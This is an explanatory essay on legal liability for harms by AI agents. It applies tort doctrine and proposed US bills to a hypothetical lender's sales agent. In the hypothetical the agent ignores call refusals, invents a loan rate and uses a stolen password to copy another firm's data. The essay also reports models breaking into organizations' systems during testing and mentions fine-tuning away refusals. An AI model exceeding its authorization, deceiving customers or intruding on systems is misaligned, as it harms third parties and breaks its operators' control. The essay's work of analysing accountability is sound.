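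The economic-loss rule also leaves a gap in negligence law. In Ramakrishnan's example, a sales agent defrauds a customer because its developer was careless, yet the customer probably has no negligence claim against the developer. Ramakrishnan would have courts recognize a duty to take care not to release agents that do things the law would treat as crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did them. Ramakrishnan would also let a claim reach a jury on evidence of a clear malfunction, without further proof of carelessness. Together these changes would give the firm in act D a much better claim against the provider. Lyons leaves some room for such reforms, accepting that AI may expose gaps in the general law.

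### Shared liability and compensation funds

Haykel surveys several policies and suggests combining them, without endorsing one scheme. The policies include liability, limited immunity for developers that submit to audits, and funds that compensate victims without deciding who was at fault. One version of the immunity would block claims by businesses that chose to deploy a certified agent, but not claims by outsiders. The lender could not sue the provider under that version, but the firm in act D could.

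Compensation funds already exist for other risks. The US vaccine injury programme has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s. Another fund pays victims of oil spills when the responsible company can't or won't pay, then tries to recover the money from that company.

If a fund paid for all the harm in act A out of a flat levy on AI companies, neither the lender nor the provider would save anything by taking precautions, and the total cost could go back to $2 million. If the fund instead paid the victims quickly and then billed each company for its share, both companies would still have reason to take precautions. The victims would get their money without a lawsuit, though the fund and the companies might still end up in court.

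Setting a fund's fees is also as hard as setting insurance premiums. If joining is voluntary, developers with the safest products may stay out to avoid subsidizing the others. Haykel proposes starting with narrow trials, such as a fund for unauthorized transactions by financial agents.

### When the defendant cannot pay

Suppose the lender in act A is worth only $500,000 and is the only company liable. Without the filter, it owes $2 million and goes bankrupt. With the filter, it spends $100,000, owes $600,000 and still goes bankrupt, so it has no financial reason to buy the filter. The provider isn't liable, so it has no financial reason to act either. The harm stays at $2 million, and the people called recover at most a quarter of it.

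Hay and Spier reached the same result in theory. They found that holding only the user liable in that case leads to too little care, too few safety features and too much activity. Their remedy is to have the user pay first and the manufacturer cover the shortfall. Under that rule, the provider in this example would make the fix to reduce the shortfall. The lender could then avoid bankruptcy by buying the filter, because the filter and the remaining harm would total $400,000. Both parties would take precautions, and the provider would pay only its $50,000.

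Hay and Spier found in a later version of their paper that when customers differ, for example if some are much richer than others, the remedy can distort both the amount sold and the safety of the product. User-only liability may then be better.

An even split would also work for this lender, since it could afford its half. A negligence rule would work too, because spending $100,000 on the filter would free the lender from all liability.

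The problem is much harder when the provider itself cannot pay. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets choosing a safety programme for a model that could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those figures.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to society | Developer's expected loss if always liable |
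|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

Under strict liability, the developer picks the basic programme because, including its expected loss, that costs it $60 million and the advanced one would cost $75 million. Under negligence, it would pick the advanced programme if courts accepted that as reasonable care, because it would then pay $50 million and owe no damages. This supports Ramakrishnan's view that negligence gives better incentives to companies facing bankruptcy.

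But the comprehensive programme would be best for society, and the threat of a $5 billion loss can't make it worthwhile for the developer under either rule, because the developer's expected loss is only $100 million even if it takes no precautions. Ramakrishnan wants regulation before release for risks this large.

Weil would instead add punitive damages after smaller incidents that could easily have been catastrophic, so that developers pay for the risk while they can still afford to. How much harm the damages can account for depends on how often such incidents occur. If there are 1,000 for every catastrophe, the limit is 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but if there are only ten, it falls to ten times that loss, which Weil accepts might not be enough.

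### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Its developer may not know who is using it and cannot correct copies already downloaded. If the lender's agent ran on such a model, the developer could reduce the harm in act A only before release. It might also have no revenue from the lender to cover a claim, and no contract that lets it require the lender to use a filter. These limits favour making the deployer liable. A rule that made the developer cover every shortfall might end free releases, along with the independent safety research and competition they allow.

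Exempting open models completely would create the opposite problem, because a developer could escape liability by giving its model away. Strict liability has a similar weakness. Ramakrishnan points out that victims of a cyberattack will often struggle to prove which open model the attacker used, whereas a provider that runs its own model can keep logs. A developer that is liable for all traceable harm therefore has some reason to release its model openly. Under negligence, releasing a risky model openly can itself count as careless, which gives the developer a reason to hesitate.

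Weil thinks the developer of an open model could plausibly be liable even after someone has modified it. But no lawsuit could hold a company liable for the subtler effect of a release that helps its rivals catch up and pushes them all to launch products carelessly.

### Small firms

Lyons and AI Frontiers raise the concern that special liability rules favour big companies, which can afford the audits, lawyers and insurance. This concern is strongest for rules that require paperwork. Weil argues that strict liability avoids the problem because it imposes no compliance requirements that could vary by state. It does avoid the paperwork, but a single large claim can still bankrupt a start-up, and small companies usually find it harder to set money aside for one.

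Deployer liability also has a problem when the deployer is a small firm. Suppose a lender makes 5,000 calls a month and its agent ignores refusals at the same rate as before. The calls cause $100,000 of harm, and the filter would cost $100,000 but prevent only $70,000 of the harm. Under Hand's formula, the lender isn't careless for going without the filter, so the people it calls can't recover anything from it under negligence. Strict liability would make the lender compensate them, but it still wouldn't buy the filter.

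A vendor could build the same filter once and supply it to 20 such lenders. At $5,000 per lender, the filter would be worthwhile because it would prevent $70,000 of harm at each one. For small deployers, the cheapest avoider may therefore be the vendor between the lender and the model provider, a company often left out of arguments about "developers" and "users".

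## Proposed US liability laws and how they divide responsibility

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, may not make anybody liable for act D, in which the lender's agent used a stolen password to copy another firm's contact data. If an employee of the lender had done the same, that employee would probably have committed a federal crime. One bill in Congress would close this gap, and others would change AI liability much more broadly.

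### What the hacking law leaves open

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and obtains information from it. Victims can also sue. But *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) points out that Congress wrote the law's state-of-mind requirements for human beings. No court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system breaks in.

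Liability depends heavily on what the people behind the agent knew, according to Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026). If the lender had told the agent to break in, a court would probably treat the agent as the lender's tool. If the lender had given a vague goal to an agent it knew could hack, a court might ask whether the break-in was foreseeable enough to make the lender a knowing participant. Intent is hardest to prove when neither the developer nor the operator could have anticipated the break-in. In act D the lender set a broad sales goal and apparently never considered that its agent might hack, so a prosecutor would have little evidence of intent.

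Cohen and colleagues think a clause about recklessly causing damage might apply to a company that disables a model's safeguards and leaves it connected to outside networks. But the clause still requires the access to be intentional, even if the damage is only reckless, and copying data may not count as damage. They also cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld a conviction over a self-replicating program that spread across university and military computers without further direction. Unlike the lender, which meant its agent to sell loans, the program's creator meant it to enter other people's computers.

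The law becomes more useful once somebody has complained. Amazon sued Perplexity because its AI browser allegedly kept entering Amazon customers' accounts, with the customers' permission, after Amazon had withdrawn Amazon's permission. A court granted a preliminary injunction, but as of July 2026 it was on hold pending an appeal. Alston & Bird note that the court focused on the continued access rather than on whether a human had directed each visit. So if the firm in act D complained and the lender left the agent running, the next intrusion would be easier to call intentional.

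Gabriel Weil, the law professor who favors strict liability for frontier AI, warns that an agent might break in or steal in ways that would send a person to prison, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). He may be right about the hacking law, but his claim is too broad for current law as a whole. The harmed firm could still sue for negligence, though it would have to prove carelessness and overcome the rule on pure economic loss.

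### The case for relying on existing law

The Trump administration prefers using existing liability law to writing new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", Stanciuc reports. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, takes a similar view. In June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the Attorney General to prioritize hacking cases involving AI, but an executive order cannot change what prosecutors must prove. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force warned developers on October 9 to report incidents and repair the harm or face unspecified consequences.

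Existing law mostly does not contain the rule Bessent describes. In the lender's case, the company that created the model is the most likely to avoid liability, partly because nobody knows how courts will treat it. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, is more optimistic about the courts. He told a Senate hearing on September 30 that state tort law and the FTC's power over unfair practices could already be used to hold AI companies to account, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). But he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

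The administration's own legislative framework, from March 2026, partly conflicts with Bessent's principle because it would shield developers from liability when third parties misuse their models. A criminal who uses a model to write scam emails clearly misuses it. The lender, whose AI agent went wrong while selling loans, did not misuse the model in the ordinary sense. The provider could still argue that even an accidental violation is misuse by the customer, because its usage policy forbids unlawful use whether or not anyone intended it. If a court agreed, the shield would cover much of the unforeseen conduct that the principle seems to assign to the creator.

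### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the most detailed of the bills, the *AI LEAD Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), in September 2025. It would create a federal product liability claim for harm caused by AI. It defines AI systems as products, which would settle the dispute over whether they are. A "developer" is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, so the model provider and the platform vendor would both qualify. The lender would be a deployer because it uses the system.

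A claimant could sue a developer on any of these grounds:

- The developer designed the system carelessly.
- It carelessly failed to give adequate warnings or instructions.
- It broke an express promise about the system.
- It sold or distributed the system in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition, however careful it had been.

Several of the bill's provisions would help victims of unforeseen conduct. Its definition of "design" includes "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product", so a vendor could not easily argue that unplanned behavior was not part of its design. In a claim for careless design, a court could infer a defect without proof of a specific flaw if the incident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and was not caused solely by something else. This would greatly help a claimant whose opponents had lost the logs. The bill also counts "financial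 or reputational injury" as harm, so the economic-loss rule would not block a claim by the borrower in act B.

The borrower would still have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the actual design was manifestly unreasonable. An agent that reads rates from an approved table would be a good candidate for the alternative design.

The bill's right to sue is narrower than its definition of harm. Section headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", but only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general could bring a claim. The bill's definition of "person" lists individuals and corporations separately. In *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), the Supreme Court held that "individual" in a law on torture meant a human being. If the word means the same in this bill, the firm in act D would have suffered a harm that the bill covers but could not sue under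 it.

### What the AI LEAD Act would do to the deployer

A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or caused the harm by intentionally misusing it. Ordinary carelessness would not be enough, so a lender that never opened a transcript would not be liable under the bill for that failure, though its victims could still sue under the TCPA or state negligence law. If the developer is in the lawsuit and can pay, the court would have to dismiss a deployer that requests dismissal and is not otherwise at fault.

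The lender, as the deployer, could also be liable to the same extent as the developer if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. Suppose 1,000 borrowers in act B each lose $892 because the vendor never connected the agent to a rate table, and the vendor then goes bankrupt. The lender could owe them $892,000, even if it had been careful. The bill would let the lender seek reimbursement from the vendor, but the vendor would have no money to pay. It is also unclear what happens if the vendor is bankrupt but the model provider, which is also a developer, is not.

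Unlike the AI LEAD Act, Hay and Spier's remedy makes the user pay first, which gives a lender a reason to take precautions. The Act itself would give a lender with a solvent vendor no such reason, so the pressure to buy a filter for refusals would have to come from other laws.

The bill would bar developers from using contracts with deployers to waive rights, rule out a forum or procedure, or "unreasonably" limit liability for harm under the Act or state law. A clause requiring deployers to arbitrate would probably fail. A cap equal to a year's fees might fail too, but a court would have to decide what is unreasonable. The vendor's $120,000 cap looks low next to the lender's $2 million loss in act A, but that loss comes from the TCPA, a different federal law, so the ban may not apply to it. The bill also does not clearly void a clause that makes the customer cover claims against the provider.

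The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could adopt stronger protections. Claimants would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. The bill would cover any suit filed after it became law, even over earlier conduct, so a borrower could use a law passed in 2027 to sue over a call made in 2026.

### Whether a prompt, a tool or fine-tuning is a "substantial modification"

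A change counts as a substantial modification under the AI LEAD Act only if the deployer made it deliberately, the developer had not authorized or reasonably anticipated it, and it altered the system's purpose, function, design or manner of use. A change that only reduces a risk is not a substantial modification.

Writing a system prompt would rarely qualify. The vendor sells its agent expecting customers to write prompts, and a new sales script doesn't change the job the agent was built for. It would be different if a clinic bought an agent for appointment reminders and prompted it to recommend doses of medicine, because that changes the agent's purpose. The clinic could argue that the vendor should have anticipated such a prompt, especially if the vendor marketed the agent to clinics and didn't restrict what prompts they could write.

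Switching on a browser that the vendor supplies is clearly an authorized change. If the lender instead wrote its own software to connect the agent to a browser, against the vendor's instructions, its defense would be much weaker. It could then be liable as a developer for act D, if someone had the right to sue.

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new examples, changes the model itself. But a customer that uses the provider's own fine-tuning service for a permitted purpose has the provider's authorization. The question is harder when a company downloads an open-weight model and trains away its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Developers know that people do this, so a court might find that the developer "reasonably anticipated" it. The company that removed the safeguard could then escape liability as a modifier, which seems the wrong result. The claimant would have to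 argue that the company intentionally misused the model.

Developers would have an incentive to describe their intended uses narrowly, so that more of what customers do counts as unauthorized. The word "anticipated" limits this. If a provider sells general access to its model for building agents, sales calls would still be anticipated even if its terms forbade them. A substantial modification would free the developer from strict liability only if it was the *sole* cause of the harm. In act D, a provider whose model was defective could therefore remain liable alongside a lender that had added a browser.

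### The Hawley–Murphy bill on hacking by agents

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, address the hacking gap directly. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would make both operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. It would do so by amending the CFAA. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report, describes these conditions:

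- An operator is liable if it knows that its agent will recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- A developer is liable if it fails to adopt reasonable safeguards against hacking and knows, or should know, that its agent is capable of it.

Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases under the bill. Hawley has described it as covering reckless design and reckless deployment, according to Roll Call. However, the bill's condition for holding developers liable looks closer to ordinary negligence.

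Model providers test their models' hacking skills and publish the results, so a major provider would find it hard to deny knowing that its model can hack. Most cases would then depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. In act D, the vendor's unrestricted browser looks like a missing safeguard. The provider would answer that its usual safeguards were on, and that the agent's developer is the company that built the agent, not the company that trained the model. The lender would probably escape liability because it did not know what its agent would do. If the firm had complained after a first intrusion, the lender would be much more likely to be liable for a second.

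The CFAA bars civil claims for the negligent design of software. Unless the bill removed or narrowed that bar, developers could cite it against the claims the bill creates. The CFAA's definition of "loss" would also limit what the firm could recover. The definition covers the cost of investigating and repairing an intrusion and losses from interrupted service, but probably not the business value of copied data. If the firm spent $200,000 on its response and lost $800,000 in sales because a competitor got its contact list, it might recover only the $200,000.

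### Proposals for strict liability

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act in October 2026. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. That focus suits the strangers in act C and the firm in act D, who had no dealings with any of the companies. Stanciuc reports that developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care. How much the draft adds to the AI LEAD Act depends largely on whether claimants would still have to prove a defect. If they would, a provider whose model was as safe as its rivals' could often still win.

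The Future of Life Institute's model bill, a template for lawmakers to adopt, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. Victims could sue individually or as a class within six years of discovering their injury (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The bill would void indemnities and bar forced arbitration and liability waivers. It would leave negligence and product liability claims in place, so a victim could still sue a careless deployer. The institute has also written a separate model bill on product liability to address uncertainty over whether AI models are products.

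LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm's version of strict liability would apply to developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident kills or seriously injures someone. Ohm also suggested letting people sue developers and deployers under the CFAA when an agent commits a cyberattack. This second proposal would be more useful for act D, which hurt nobody physically.

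### Duties of care and limits on state law

In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, released a discussion draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. It would require both developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Negligence law already requires this in many cases. The new duty would help claimants most against the model provider, because they would no longer need to persuade a court that the provider owed a duty to outsiders. The draft would override some state AI regulation but let states offer greater protection, and Barnes & Thornburg think its savings clause could leave a lot of room for general state law.

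Other drafts would go further in displacing state law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would combine a duty of care with a power to block unsafe models, and would override state AI laws. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan House draft that would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". It is unclear from either description whether ordinary tort suits would survive. A general negligence rule does not target AI, but a defendant could argue that a verdict over how it trained a model amounts to state regulation of training.

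Senator Cynthia Lummis has proposed a conditional liability shield for developers of AI products that licensed professionals use, according to PYMNTS. Such a shield makes sense when a professional, such as a doctor, can check a model's suggestion before acting on it. That reasoning does not apply to an outbound agent that works alone, because nobody at the lender checks what the agent tells a borrower.

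Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026, does not settle who is liable for an agent's unauthorized acts. It would have the federal standards agency, NIST, identify or develop ways to verify an agent's identity, record its actions and limit what its user authorizes it to do. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that disputes will still arise when an agent misunderstands an instruction or exceeds its authority, such as by booking a much more expensive hotel than the user expected. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) wrote in a summary of the draft that agents with access to sensitive accounts must act in a "fiduciary-like manner" to protect users. That duty would protect the agent's own user, not the people who receive the calls in acts A and C. They would benefit mainly from better records of whose agent had called.

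### How the main proposals compare

In the table, a dash means that no clear rule on the point has emerged.

| | AI LEAD Act | Hawley–Murphy bill | CLAIM Act | TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Future of Life Institute model bill | White House framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | Developers; some deployers | Developers and operators | Developers | Developers and deployers | Frontier developers | Not developers, if others misuse the model |
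| Fault | Carelessness, broken promise or a dangerous defect | Developer: poor safeguards; operator: knowledge | None needed | Lack of care | None needed | Existing law |
| Harms | Physical, financial, reputational, some distress | Hacking damage and loss | Harm to third parties | Foreseeable harm | Catastrophes | Harm from misuse |
| Deployer's position | Liable if it modifies or misuses the system, or the developer can't pay | Liable if it knew | – | Has its own duty of care | Need not indemnify the developer; existing claims remain | Existing law |
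| Contract waivers | Restricted | – | – | – | Banned | – |
| State law | Stronger rules survive | State attorneys general can enforce | – | Partly overridden | Existing claims survive | No penalties for others' misuse |
| Stage | In committee since September 2025 | Announced around October 1, 2026 | Draft, October 2026 | Draft, March 2026 | Template | Recommendation, March 2026 |

None of these proposals appears to have become law. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. For now, people seeking compensation will mostly have to sue under existing law (Axios, *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026).

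### The four acts under three of the proposals

The AI LEAD Act, the Hawley–Murphy bill and the institute's model bill would treat the lender's month of calls very differently.

| | AI LEAD Act | Hawley–Murphy bill | Model bill on catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts A and C, unwanted calls | Probably no claim | No claim | No claim |
| Act B, the invented rate | Possible claim against the vendor | No claim | No claim |
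| Act D, the stolen data | Harm covered, but the firm may be unable to sue | Possible claim against the vendor, less likely the provider | No claim |

The people who got the unwanted calls lost no money, and two calls would rarely cause the serious distress that the AI LEAD Act seems to require. They are better off claiming the $500 per call available under the TCPA, which none of the three proposals would take away.

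For act B, liability depends on the cause of the error. If the model invented the 7% rate because the vendor had not linked the agent to the lender's rates, the borrower has a plausible design claim against the vendor. If the lender had left an old rate sheet in the prompt, the vendor's product worked as designed and the lender was merely careless. The AI LEAD Act would then give the borrower no remedy, but the borrower could still win a state-law claim against the lender for negligent misrepresentation.

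The Hawley–Murphy bill would help the firm most in act D, because it is the only one of the three that deals specifically with break-ins. The model bill would apply only if the theft led to something far worse, such as an attack that used the stolen data to shut down hospitals.

### What the states have passed

States have moved faster than Congress, but they have seldom given victims a new claim. California's AB 316 stops defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy, but claimants must still prove the rest of their case. Another California law, SB 243, lets people sue over harm from companion chatbots, according to Humanoid Liability, a website on AI law. They can recover actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, which resembles the TCPA's fixed damages. The law excludes bots that businesses use only for customer service and similar work, so it would not cover the lender's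 agent.

Texas passed a broader AI law in 2025. Most of its bans require intent, so the law does little about unintended conduct. Only the attorney general can enforce the bans. Colorado's 2024 law, as first enacted, required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions such as lending. It also left enforcement to the attorney general.

California's SB 1047 is the best-known bill that nearly became law. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and would have let the attorney general sue. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it applied to models based on their size and cost, not on whether they were deployed in risky settings. His objection is a version of the argument for holding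 deployers responsible. It is a fair criticism of a law covering agents like the lender's, whose browser mattered more than its model's size, but it is weaker against a law meant to prevent disasters that a powerful model could cause almost anywhere.

### The main objections

Opponents argue that new liability would slow American AI companies while China catches up. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) predicts that the AI LEAD Act would set back AI and the economy, and several Republican senators at the September hearing stressed competition with China. The sponsors reply, in a summary from the US Senate Judiciary Committee, that the bill does not prescribe how companies build their systems. The Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* adds that clear liability would give developers a reason to design carefully from the start.

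That reply is incomplete, because the prospect of large damages can discourage useful features even if no rule forbids them. But the bill would also apply to Chinese developers, who would face the same claims and would have to appoint a representative in the United States before offering their systems there. If a foreign developer stayed beyond the courts' reach, the American business using its model could owe whatever the developer would have owed. A lender choosing between two similar models would then have a good reason to pick the one whose developer the lender's customers could sue.

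Bexis (2025), writing on a blog for defense lawyers, objects that the AI LEAD Act's findings treat chatbots' responsibility for deaths as established, when no court had yet found a company liable. Congress should be careful about stating disputed facts in a statute. But it can decide who should pay for future harm without waiting for a verdict, and cases such as *Garcia* tend to settle before reaching one.

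Another concern about the Hawley–Murphy bill is that it could punish executives criminally for harm they never intended. 葉 reports that Murphy said executives could face prison, and a "should have known" test would not require intent. The threat of prison could also discourage companies from checking whether their models have misbehaved. Cohen and colleagues recount that Anthropic discovered in July 2026, while reviewing its own test records, that its models had broken into three organizations' systems, and that two of the three had not noticed. A company whose executives risked prison might be slower to start such a review, or might have lawyers control what it wrote down.

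Supporters can answer that failing to look would be evidence that the company should have known. This argument works if prosecutors find out about the incident some other way, which is less likely when the victim hasn't noticed. Limiting the negligence standard to civil claims, and reserving prison for people who knew what their agents were doing, would address most of the objection and still let the firm in act D recover its costs.
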